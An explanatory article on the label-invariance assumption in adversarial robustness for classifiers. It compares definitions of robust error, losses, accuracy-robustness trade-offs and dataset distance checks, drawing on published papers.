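# Does an adversarial change leave the true label unchanged? The label-invariance assumption in robust learning

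## What the assumption says and why it was adopted

An adversarially robust machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (a photograph, an email, a program file) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Training fits f to labeled examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a good image classifier return the wrong label. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

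Judging a prediction wrong requires a correct label to compare it with. The source of the correct label for any input x is called the label oracle, and its label is written O(x). The oracle might be a panel of people for photographs, a known generating process for synthetic data, or a formal rule for a question such as whether a number is prime. A dataset records O(x) only for the inputs it contains, which do not include an image that an attacker has just altered. Most robustness research therefore assumes that the alteration left the correct label unchanged. This assumption is called label invariance, and the field's scores and training methods both depend on it.

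### Changes, distances and worst cases

The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker is allowed to produce. For images, researchers usually take S(x) to be a ball, meaning all images within distance ε of x, measured with a norm. Three norms are common. As an example, an attacker might add 0.1 to each pixel of a tiny grey image whose four pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

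- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.1.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, here √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed at all, here 4.

If the first pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other three stay the same, the same norms are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint overall brightening but rules out the single bright dot, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel does the opposite.

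Robust error is the share of test inputs x for which at least one member of S(x) makes the model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that many papers measure it as the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is the worst change the attack could find inside the ball and y is the label of the starting image. Testers can't try every image in the ball, so they run a search, typically by following the gradient of the model's loss. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

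Adversarial training builds the same worst case into the fitting of the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) begins with an exact specification of the attacks that the model should resist, and from there derives a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. With w for the model's weights and L for the training loss, the problem is:

min over w of Σₙ [ max over x′ in S(xₙ) of L(f(x′; w), yₙ) ]

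The inner step searches S(xₙ) for the altered input x′ with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The label yₙ stays fixed during the search, so label invariance is part of the training objective as well as the test metric.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that the model's answer cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that every certificate then available covered one particular norm ball. A certificate also proves only that the answer is constant. If the correct label changes somewhere inside the certified ball, a constant answer must be wrong on some input in that ball, so the certificate proves that the model errs.

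All of this concerns an attacker who alters an input after the model has been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong function. Labels are part of that data, and the attacker may be able to change them too. That the labels stay unchanged is then a limit on the attacker that researchers must state, rather than a background assumption.

### Label invariance in one formula

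Label invariance holds for an input x when

O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The formula does not include the model f. Whether it holds depends on the task and the perturbation set, so improving the model cannot make it hold, and one can check it before training anything.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) make the assumption explicit in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, writing that adversarial examples are "assumed to be label-invariant". They add that a norm constraint usually enforces this for images but might not be enough for other kinds of data.

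In the smallest example from Stutz and colleagues, one class contains only the number 0 and the other only the number ε. Separating the two is trivial, yet no classifier looks robust against an attacker who may move an input by ε, because the attacker can turn 0 into ε. But the true label of the moved input is now that of the other class, so a model that returns that label is right. Stutz and colleagues therefore count x′ as an adversarial example only if f(x′) ≠ y while y is still the most probable label of x′ under the true data distribution.

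Stutz and colleagues use this definition to dispute an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict on certain data. The attacker in that argument may shift a feature so far that the correct label changes, and under Stutz and colleagues' definition the result is not an adversarial example. They grant that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. Their definition is also incomplete, because it requires x′ to have some chance of occurring in the data, and the same paper gives evidence that ordinary adversarial images have none. For those images the data distribution supplies no label, so the label must again come from people.

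Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) were just as explicit in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, a paper on whether altered images can also mislead people who see them only briefly. They scored models against the label that people had given to the clean image, and they assumed that their small changes were "insufficient to change the true class". They did not go further because a photograph with a pattern added to it probably no longer shows any real scene, so it is harder to say what its true class is than to say whether a number is prime.

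The assumption is still in use. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a linear model that faces "a label-preserving adversary". The assumption holds in their setting because the correct label is defined as a multiple of one input coordinate, so an attacker who changes only the other coordinates cannot change the label. This argument does not apply to photographs, which have no such coordinate.

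### Why researchers settled on a small ball

Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, where error is judged against a standard of correct behaviour. This is much broader than a definition limited to small changes to clean images, because the input need not resemble any original. One of his examples is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

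Measuring error under this definition requires a new label O(x′) for every altered input. Attacks produce new inputs for each model they target, and adversarial training produces new ones at every step. For photographs the oracle is a person, and Goodfellow describes labelling all attack images by hand as slow and expensive. The alternative is to keep each altered image so close to a labelled one that the label must still hold, and then reuse that label.

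The argument for assuming that changes with a small ℓ∞ norm preserve the label goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, they argued, a classifier should not answer differently, at least "for problems with well-separated classes". Changes this small can still cause errors. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

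The 1/255 argument applies to any 8-bit image but covers only very small budgets. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their attack with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the encoding after the model's own rescaling. For MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25, more than sixty times the 1/255 step, so they needed another justification. They noted that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This justification is specific to MNIST, so anyone who uses a budget of that size on new data has to justify it again.

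Adversarial training with the copied labels reduced one kind of neural network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to a model requesting labels for new points, but with the human labeller replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

On this account the ball is small because labels run out, and whether a person can see the change is beside the point. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes imperceptible. He would rather test models on every possible input, if only there were a way to label them all, and he recommends making ε as large as the classes permit. How large that is depends on the norm. He compared pairs of MNIST digits from different classes with a 4 to which he had added heavy random noise, leaving out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s:

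| Pair of images | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, the closest pair by ℓ0 | 63 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by ℓ2 | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by ℓ∞ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In ℓ2 distance, the noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 than some 9s are, so an ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 can also include images from another class. In ℓ∞ distance, the noise measures 0.3, while the nearest change of class is 0.76 away. Goodfellow concedes that ℓ0 does better on other examples, and he mainly wants to discourage the use of ℓ2.

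Invariance already fails for at least one of these two images at a radius of 0.38, half the 0.76 distance between them. An image halfway between that 4 and that 9 lies within 0.38 of both, and its correct label cannot be both 4 and 9. This argument does not apply at a radius of 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, but that does not show 0.3 to be safe, since the label of some other digit may change within that distance.

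### Attackers who need not stay close

Gilmer and colleagues went looking for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and they found no compelling case. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. Spammers compose images from scratch, with no original to stay near. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. (Whether the oracle should still return "stop sign" for a bag is a fair question, and a norm does not help with it.)

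Some of these cases give a stronger reason to assume label invariance than the small size of the change. A spam message that no longer delivers its advertisement is useless to the spammer, and malware that no longer works is useless to its author, so the attacker has an incentive to preserve the correct label. The perturbation set then contains every version that still serves the attacker's purpose. Malware authors already encrypt their payloads and randomise the decryption code, which changes much of the file without changing what it does.

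Gilmer and colleagues also tried this on digits. They took the best MNIST defence of the time, a model built to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, and changed background pixels without altering the digit. Robustness fell to 0%. The changes were so large in every norm that a ball around the clean image wide enough to include the altered image would also contain images of other digits. No radius can therefore cover this attack while including only images with the same label.

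Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, defends the norm ball as a toy problem for basic research. He had hoped that a method that solved it would also work on inputs that are hard to label. By 2018 the best results came from optimising the ball metric directly, and they did not carry over. The same MNIST defence broke when attackers switched from the ℓ∞ ball to one that limits the summed size of the pixel changes.

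### What a builder or a judge has to decide

Anyone who builds a robust classifier or evaluates a claim of robustness must decide what counts as an error. They can compare the model's answer on the altered input x′ with the label of the original input x or with the correct label of x′. The two comparisons can give different results when the alteration changes the correct label.

Using the correct label of x′ requires a way to obtain it. For photographs, people have to label the altered images, and researchers must decide how many images to have labeled and what to do when the labelers disagree. For a program file, a check that the file still does what its author intended may replace human labeling.

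Standard adversarial training gives every altered input the label of the original, so a developer who uses it assumes the label is unchanged, even without having considered the question. The developer can accept that assumption, shrink the perturbation set until copying the label is safe, or treat inputs whose label is in doubt some other way.

A claim that covers poisoning must also specify whether the attacker can change training labels, how many, and whether the examples the attacker inserts must be correctly labeled. A budget ε in pixel units limits only changes to inputs, so these conditions have to be stated separately.

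## Deciding what counts as an error when the label can change

The label an evaluator uses to score a model's prediction on an altered input affects both the score and which theorems about robustness are true. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on one comparison, and Wang, Webb and Rainforth's *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that papers often leave theirs implicit.

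### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with f(x′), the model's answer on the altered input:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), the model's own answer on the original.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ O(x), the correct label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ O(x′), the correct label of the altered input.

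Diochnos and colleagues call the resulting robust error the risk of f.

The prediction-change definition doesn't use the correct label, so a filter that answers "spam" to every email has zero risk under it. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, so the model must output the correct label of x. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds if it moves x to an input on which the model f disagrees with the true label given by O.

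The corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are identical if O(x′) = O(x) for every allowed change. Diochnos and colleagues call this label-invariance assumption "truth proximity". Prediction change matches the other two conditions only if the model was also right on x. They accept both assumptions for images that look alike to people, but not in general. Without label invariance, a perfect classifier, with f = O everywhere, still has zero error-region risk because it gets no input wrong, but its risk under the other two definitions can be large.

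Prediction change can also overstate a model's robustness. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, and both the oracle and the model are monotone conjunctions, rules that return 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. The oracle's list has 4 bits, and the model's list has those 4 and 16 more. On a typical string, about ten of the model's 20 bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all ten to change the model's answer. Making the model wrong takes far fewer flips. The attacker can set the oracle's four bits to 1 and leave at least one of the other 16 at 0, so that the correct label becomes 1 while the model still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average number of flips needed is half the length of the model's list (plus a negligible term) for prediction change, and at most one more than the length of the shorter list for the error region. In this example, those averages are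 10 flips and at most 5. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces lists that are too long in this way, so a test based on prediction change would overstate the robustness of its output.

### Four losses and how they relate

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study learners that may decline to answer. To specify exactly what a guaranteed answer ensures, they define four losses, each equal to 1 if some permitted change produces an error and 0 otherwise. In the formulas, 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

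- Stability loss: max over x′ in S(x) of 1[f(x′) ≠ O(x)]
- True-label loss: max over x′ in S(x) of 1[f(x′) ≠ O(x′)]
- Constrained-adversary loss: max over x′ in S(x) with O(x′) = O(x) of 1[f(x′) ≠ O(x′)]
- Incentive-aware loss: max over x′ in T(x) of 1[f(x′) ≠ O(x)], where T(x) is S(x) if O(x) = 0 and contains only x if O(x) = 1

The incentive-aware loss fits decisions in which label 1 is the outcome people want, such as approval of a loan. Someone who already deserves approval has no reason to alter anything. (The loss still compares with the original label, so it counts an approval as an error even if the applicant's changes really made them creditworthy.)

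*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses another pair of terms, "exact" in the ball and "constant" in the ball. The vocabularies correspond as follows.

| Loss | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues | Labels it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball | O(x) |
| True-label | Error region | Exact in the ball | O(x′) for every x′ in S(x) |
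| Constrained-adversary | Close to "strong" adversarial risk | none | O(x′) for every x′ in S(x) |
| Incentive-aware | none | none | O(x) |
| No counterpart | Prediction change | none | None |

"Strong" risk counts an error only when the model's answer f(x′) differs from both correct labels, O(x) and O(x′). With two classes, this forces O(x′) = O(x), as in the constrained-adversary loss. With more classes, the correct label can change. For example, if an attacker turns a 3 into an 8 and the model answers 5, the answer differs from both labels.

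Some of the losses are stricter than others. Zero true-label loss at x implies zero constrained-adversary loss at x, because both losses make the same comparison and the constrained attacker chooses from a subset of the same changes. Zero stability loss also implies zero constrained-adversary loss, because O(x) and O(x′) are equal on that subset. It implies zero incentive-aware loss as well, because the incentive-aware attacker has fewer changes to choose from.

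Stability loss and true-label loss do not imply each other. If both are zero at x, then f(x′) equals both O(x) and O(x′) for every x′ in S(x), so the correct label is constant on S(x). Every classifier therefore incurs at least one of the two losses at any input where label invariance fails. Where label invariance holds, O(x′) equals O(x), so the condition in the constrained-adversary loss excludes nothing, and the stability, true-label and constrained-adversary losses reduce to the same formula. The incentive-aware loss can still be lower because it holds some inputs fixed.

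Balcan and colleagues point out that a developer can compute the stability and incentive-aware losses on training data, which records O(x), while the other two losses require O(x′), where x′ may be far from anything in the data. To get O(x′), the developer would need what Gourdeau and colleagues describe as membership queries, the ability to ask the oracle for the label of any chosen input. Finding the worst x′ is a separate difficulty that affects all four losses.

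Wang and colleagues adopt the corrupted-instance definition because, they argue, the error region usually can't be measured. Diochnos and colleagues keep the error region as the definition and allow the others as approximations for testers who lack labels. Their policy has the practical advantage of letting a tester ask how far off the approximation is. Let v be the share of test inputs for which the correct label changes within S(x). On all other inputs the stability and true-label losses agree, so the two error rates differ by at most v. A tester who has measured the stability error and has an upper bound on v can therefore calculate a range for the true-label error. The stability error is an upper bound on the constrained-adversary error for any v.

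### Two classifiers on an interval

Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The correct label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and the attacker may move an input by at most 0.1. One classifier is perfect. A second switches from 0 to 1 at 0.55, so without an attack it mislabels the 5% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.55.

| Error rate | Switches at 0.5 (perfect) | Switches at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 5% |
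| Prediction change | 20% | 20% |
| Stability | 20% | 20% |
| True-label | 0% | 25% |
| Constrained-adversary | 0% | 15% |
| Incentive-aware | 10% | 10% |

An attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the point where the true label switches. The perfect classifier's prediction then differs from the original input's label, which gives a stability error of 20%. The prediction is still correct for the changed input, so the true-label and constrained-adversary errors are zero. Under the incentive-aware loss, only inputs with label 0 move, so only those between 0.4 and 0.5 can cross.

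For the classifier that switches at 0.55, the stability error is again 20%. Inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 can reach 0.55 and receive a 1 (5%), and inputs between 0.5 and 0.65 either already receive a 0 or can move to a point that does (15%). A true-label error occurs when the attacker can move an input to between 0.5 and 0.55, which is possible from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65. Requiring the label to stay the same removes the starting points below 0.5 and leaves 15%. The incentive-aware error consists of the inputs between 0.45 and 0.5, which move, and the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, which the model misclassifies at their original positions.

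So the two classifiers have equal stability error, though one of them is never wrong. Neither more test data nor a better training method would separate them, because 20% is the lowest stability error that any classifier can reach here. The proof pairs each x between 0.3 and 0.5 with x + 0.2. The attacker can move both to x + 0.1, where the model gives a single answer. The two originals have different labels, so the model errs on at least one of each pair. Every switch point from 0.4 to 0.6 attains this minimum. A developer who minimises stability loss could therefore end up at 0.6, with 10% ordinary error, and be unable to tell from the robust score.

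### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and researchers have argued over whether this is unavoidable. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of loss.

In most of these theorems labels are noisy, so the same input may appear with either label. The oracle is usually the Bayes classifier, which returns the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which ordinary and robust training share an optimum: for every x and every x′ in S(x), x and x′ have the same most probable label. The attacker may still reduce that label's probability, for example from 95% to 55%, as long as it remains the most probable.

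For any classifier, robust error (here the stability kind, with the original label) is at least as large as ordinary error, because the attacker can leave x unchanged. That ordinary error is at least the Bayes classifier's. Under the condition, the Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout S(x), so its robust error equals its ordinary error. This step relies on label invariance. Therefore, no classifier can have lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. The result also assumes unlimited data and a class of models that includes the Bayes classifier.

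A trade-off can appear with limited data even when the condition holds. Raghunathan and colleagues build a regression task in which nearly all inputs are whole numbers, the target is the number itself, and small shifts around each number leave the target unchanged, so the true function is a staircase. With 40 samples, ordinary training finds a straight line that predicts well on the common inputs, but robust training has to fit flat steps and predicts badly where it has seen no data. With 25,000 samples, the robust model does well.

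They see a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The gap in ordinary accuracy narrowed as the training set grew. A drop in accuracy after robust training is therefore weak evidence that labels have changed inside the ball, because too little data can cause the same drop.

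In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. Another d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, for a small η. Any single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but their average predicts it with over 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 10,000.

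The attacker may shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, which moves the weak features from the distribution of one class to that of the other. Tsipras and colleagues show that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. For p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

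The conflict arises from assuming that y stays fixed while the attacker changes x. With η = 3/√d, the shifted weak features typically favour the other class by about e¹⁸ (tens of millions) to 1, while the strong feature favours the original label by only 19 to 1. The most probable label of the altered input has therefore usually changed, which was Stutz and colleagues' objection. If a classifier predicts this new label, the stability loss counts an error but the true-label loss does not.

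Tsipras and colleagues concede that they implicitly assumed a task on which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. They still think such tasks are realistic, because models outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. This is a serious reply, but it depends on who the oracle is. If the oracle is a person who perceives only the strong feature, the attack does not change the correct label, and the model that relied on the weak features is wrong. But this person agrees with the dataset's labels only 95% of the time. The two sources of labels therefore conflict, and no definition of robustness can settle which one the model should follow.

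*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a base classifier g, such as human vision, as the oracle. A change from x to x′ counts as adversarial only if the model classifies x correctly, g gives x and x′ the same label, and the model gets x′ wrong. This is the constrained-adversary loss with ordinary errors removed. Training minimises R + λA, where R is ordinary error, A is this adversarial error and λ sets the weight of A.

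If g is the Bayes classifier, the two terms do not conflict for any λ. It has the lowest possible R and an A of zero, so it minimises the sum, and any other minimiser must match its ordinary error. If g is not the Bayes classifier, as with the person who perceives only the strong feature, different classifiers minimise the two terms and the trade-off returns. The conflict therefore disappears when the labels in the data and the labels used to judge robustness come from the same oracle.

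Suggala and colleagues also ask what happens without the restriction to label-preserving changes. The conflict still disappears if, for almost every input, a Bayes classifier's prediction stays the same under every change the attacker can make. They call this a margin condition, and it is again label invariance. If no Bayes classifier satisfies it, then for every sufficiently large λ the minimiser has lower ordinary accuracy than the best achievable.

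In the interval example, with λ = 2 and A measured as stability error minus ordinary error, the perfect classifier scores 0 + 2 × 20% = 40%. The classifier that switches at 0.6 scores 10% + 2 × 10% = 30%, so training, which minimizes this score, selects it over the perfect one. With Suggala and colleagues' restriction, the perfect classifier scores 0 and training selects it instead.

A test of the margin condition used two squares of points, each separated from the midline by a margin of 1. A different class dominated each square, and 30% of the labels in each were wrong. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept the best possible error of 30% for attacks up to size 1. For larger attacks, error could rise when λ was large.

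Robust training can still be necessary even when accuracy and robustness are compatible. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible, yet an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the correct label. The classifier puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features, and the attacker changes all of those features at once.

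Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, measure how badly the margin condition fails using the margin rate Φ(r), the probability that an input lies within r of a change in the Bayes classifier's prediction. The classifier with the lowest stability error at radius r has ordinary error at most Φ(r) above the best possible. On the interval, Φ(r) = 2r, so that classifier's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible at a radius of 0.1, and at most 2 points below at a radius of 0.01.

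The guarantee can fail abruptly. Chowdhury and Urner prove that for some well-separated data, a radius only slightly too large makes the robust optimum and the Bayes classifier disagree on half of all inputs. For example, with two equally likely inputs, one from each class, a classifier can be perfect and robust at any radius up to half the distance between them. Just beyond that radius, the balls around the two inputs overlap, so every classifier has a stability error of at least 50%, and one that always predicts the same label does as well as any other.

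Their remedy is a radius that varies with the input. A classifier should be constant around x for as far as the Bayes classifier is constant there, and no further. Their later paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), also argues for this locally adaptive loss. The Bayes classifier's adaptive loss equals its ordinary loss by construction, so the conflict goes away. However, the exact version penalizes small misplacements of the boundary heavily. On the interval, the classifier that switches at 0.55 has an error rate of 50%, because it fails at every input above 0.5, where its constant region always stops 0.05 short.

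Computing the exact loss also requires knowing the Bayes classifier, so Chowdhury and Urner substitute a ball around x whose radius is a fraction c of the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. With c no larger than ½, balls with different labels never overlap. With c = ½ and plentiful data, the same misplaced classifier has an error of about 10% on the interval. This substitution assumes that the label does not change inside the ball.

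*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* traces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to a definition of robust error that forces the model to be locally constant, and proposes a replacement in which the ideal output may change with the input. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that a robust and accurate classifier should exist because real image datasets have a gap between examples of different classes. This separation shows that a classifier can be constant around every image in the dataset without contradicting any recorded label. That result concerns stability loss and doesn't establish whether the correct label is constant between the recorded images.

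### What a learner can achieve under each definition

The choice of definition also determines which tasks a learner can master. Gourdeau and colleagues study this for strings of n bits, where the attacker may flip up to ρ of them. Under constant-in-the-ball robustness, which is zero stability loss, some tasks are impossible even for a learner who knows the oracle completely. The simplest example is a parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always changes the label, so the perfect classifier has a stability loss of 100%. This happens because the definition requires a constant answer where the true label varies. It can be satisfied only if the two classes remain disjoint after each is expanded by ρ flips.

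Gourdeau and colleagues prefer exact-in-the-ball robustness, which is zero true-label loss, because the perfect classifier always satisfies it. But that classifier can be hard to find. Suppose the label is either the first or the second bit of a string, and the two bits are equal in all the data. A learner can't tell from any sample which bit determines the label, though either guess gives perfect ordinary accuracy. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates a string on which the two rules disagree. Any prediction on that string is wrong under one of the rules, so for at least one of them the model's true-label error is 50% or more.

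They generalise this to a theorem. No learner can robustly learn a non-trivial class of rules under every distribution of inputs from a number of random examples that grows only polynomially with n. A class is trivial if it contains at most two rules, which disagree on every input. The result holds even if the attacker can flip only a single bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. Learning fails because the attacker can move test inputs to places where the training data carries no information about the oracle, while the loss still counts any disagreement with the oracle there as an error.

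The constrained-adversary loss would not help with the two-bit example. A learner would still have to know which flips preserve the label, and when the two shared bit values are equally common, it would still err at least half the time, averaged over the two rules.

Learning becomes possible again if the distribution is restricted or the learner has better access to the oracle. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that monotone conjunctions can be robustly learned under reasonably smooth distributions, including the uniform one, if the attacker's budget grows no faster than log n. If the budget grows faster, polynomially many examples are not enough under the uniform distribution, because long conjunctions are almost never true. A conjunction of 40 bits is true on about one random string in a trillion, so a learner sees only 0 labels and can't tell two such conjunctions apart, but an attacker with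 enough flips can reach the strings on which they differ.

A learner that can choose which inputs to have labeled does not have this problem. To find the bits in a conjunction, it submits strings that are all 1s except for a single 0 and notes which ones make the label 0. It can also learn parities exactly with n queries, so its true-label error on them is zero, while the same classifier's stability error remains at 100%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that exact-in-the-ball robustness has been studied much less than constant-in-the-ball robustness.

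Some limits on robustness under the true-label loss don't depend on how the classifier is learned. Diochnos and colleagues show that if inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who flips about 117 bits can raise the error to 50%. This is because any set containing 1% of the strings lies within that many flips of half of all strings. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to many other spaces with the same property. The argument makes no assumption about whether the flips preserve the label. It applies only to classifiers with some initial error, and Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not yet apply to distributions like those of real images.

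### Choosing the loss that fits a claim

Researchers who claim only that a model's answer stays the same within a perturbation budget should report stability error and call the property stability. Measuring stability error requires no labels beyond those in the dataset. It is also the right measure, even where the true label changes, if the application needs the label of the original input. For example, a bank that reads a tampered cheque needs the amount the customer wrote.

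Claiming that a model is correct on whatever input it receives requires the true-label loss. This loss is appropriate when the consequence depends on what the input now is, as when someone has replaced a road sign with a different valid sign. A low stability error does not support the claim unless the evaluator also has an oracle for altered inputs, or at least an upper bound on v to combine with the stability error.

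The constrained-adversary loss is the natural choice for spam and malware, where an attack has to preserve what makes the input harmful. The stability error is a safe upper bound, although it may be far too high, as it is for the perfect classifier on the interval. If, in addition, only one class has a reason to attack, the incentive-aware loss avoids counting errors on attacks that nobody would make, provided that people's changes do not alter the label they deserve.

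Anyone who reports that robustness reduces accuracy should say which loss they used, who the oracle is, and whether the oracle's label is constant across the perturbation set. If the label changes and the loss is stability, part of the drop in accuracy may come from requiring wrong answers. If the label is constant, the drop must have another cause, such as too little training data or too restricted a class of models.

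## Checking image data by distance and by human relabelling

Nobody can compute the correct label of a photograph, so a developer who assumes label invariance for images has to gather evidence for it. The developer can measure distances between dataset images of different classes, which takes no new labels, or show attacked images to people and ask what they see. Distances can prove that an attack budget is too large, but not that it is small enough.

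### Measuring the gap between classes

The distance check measures how far each training image is from the nearest training image with a different label, in the attacker's norm. If the smallest of these distances is more than 2ε, no altered image can lie within ε of two training images from different classes.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues ran this search with ℓ∞ distance on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet restricted to some of its classes. The last column below is half the smallest training gap divided by the attack radius. Any value above 1 means the balls don't overlap.

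| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Half the training gap ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets pass after some cleaning. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one picture that is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. A single mislabelled duplicate reduces the smallest gap to zero, so the minimum can't be trusted until someone has looked at the closest pairs. MNIST also passes at the larger budget of 0.3 that many defences use, but half the smallest gap exceeds that budget by less than 25%.

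Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) states that half the gap is normally 3 to 7 times the usual radius. In the table, the whole gap is 3 to 7 times the radius for the first three datasets, and for SVHN half the gap is only 1.5 times the radius. The paper also extends the finding to any two data points with different ground truth, which is a claim about the oracle that a search through a dataset can't support.

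### What a wide gap leaves open

Yang and colleagues use the gap between classes to construct a classifier that is both robust and accurate. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and outputs the closest class. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so if an attacker moves it by less than r, it stays less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. The output therefore doesn't change and the classifier has zero stability loss, but the proof never uses the correct label of the altered image.

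The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels is 0.212 apart. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the first image's label stops being correct. This could happen halfway along or after a distance of 0.02, and the measured gap would be the same. The gap does set an upper limit on the safe budget. By the same midpoint argument as for Goodfellow's 4 and 9, label invariance fails for at least one of the two images at a radius of 0.106, so a budget above that is too large. The gap doesn't show whether a smaller budget is safe.

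The untested region is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 (the 0.031 in the table) lets each take up to 17 levels. The ball around one image therefore holds up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, and the dataset labels only one of them. The gap also depends on the size of the dataset. Adding images can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a small dataset looks safer than a large one from the same source.

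Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They write that some dogs may well look like cats, but that curated datasets mostly leave such pictures out. They expect close images from different classes to be too rare to appear in a test set. That is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but an attacker does not pick images at random.

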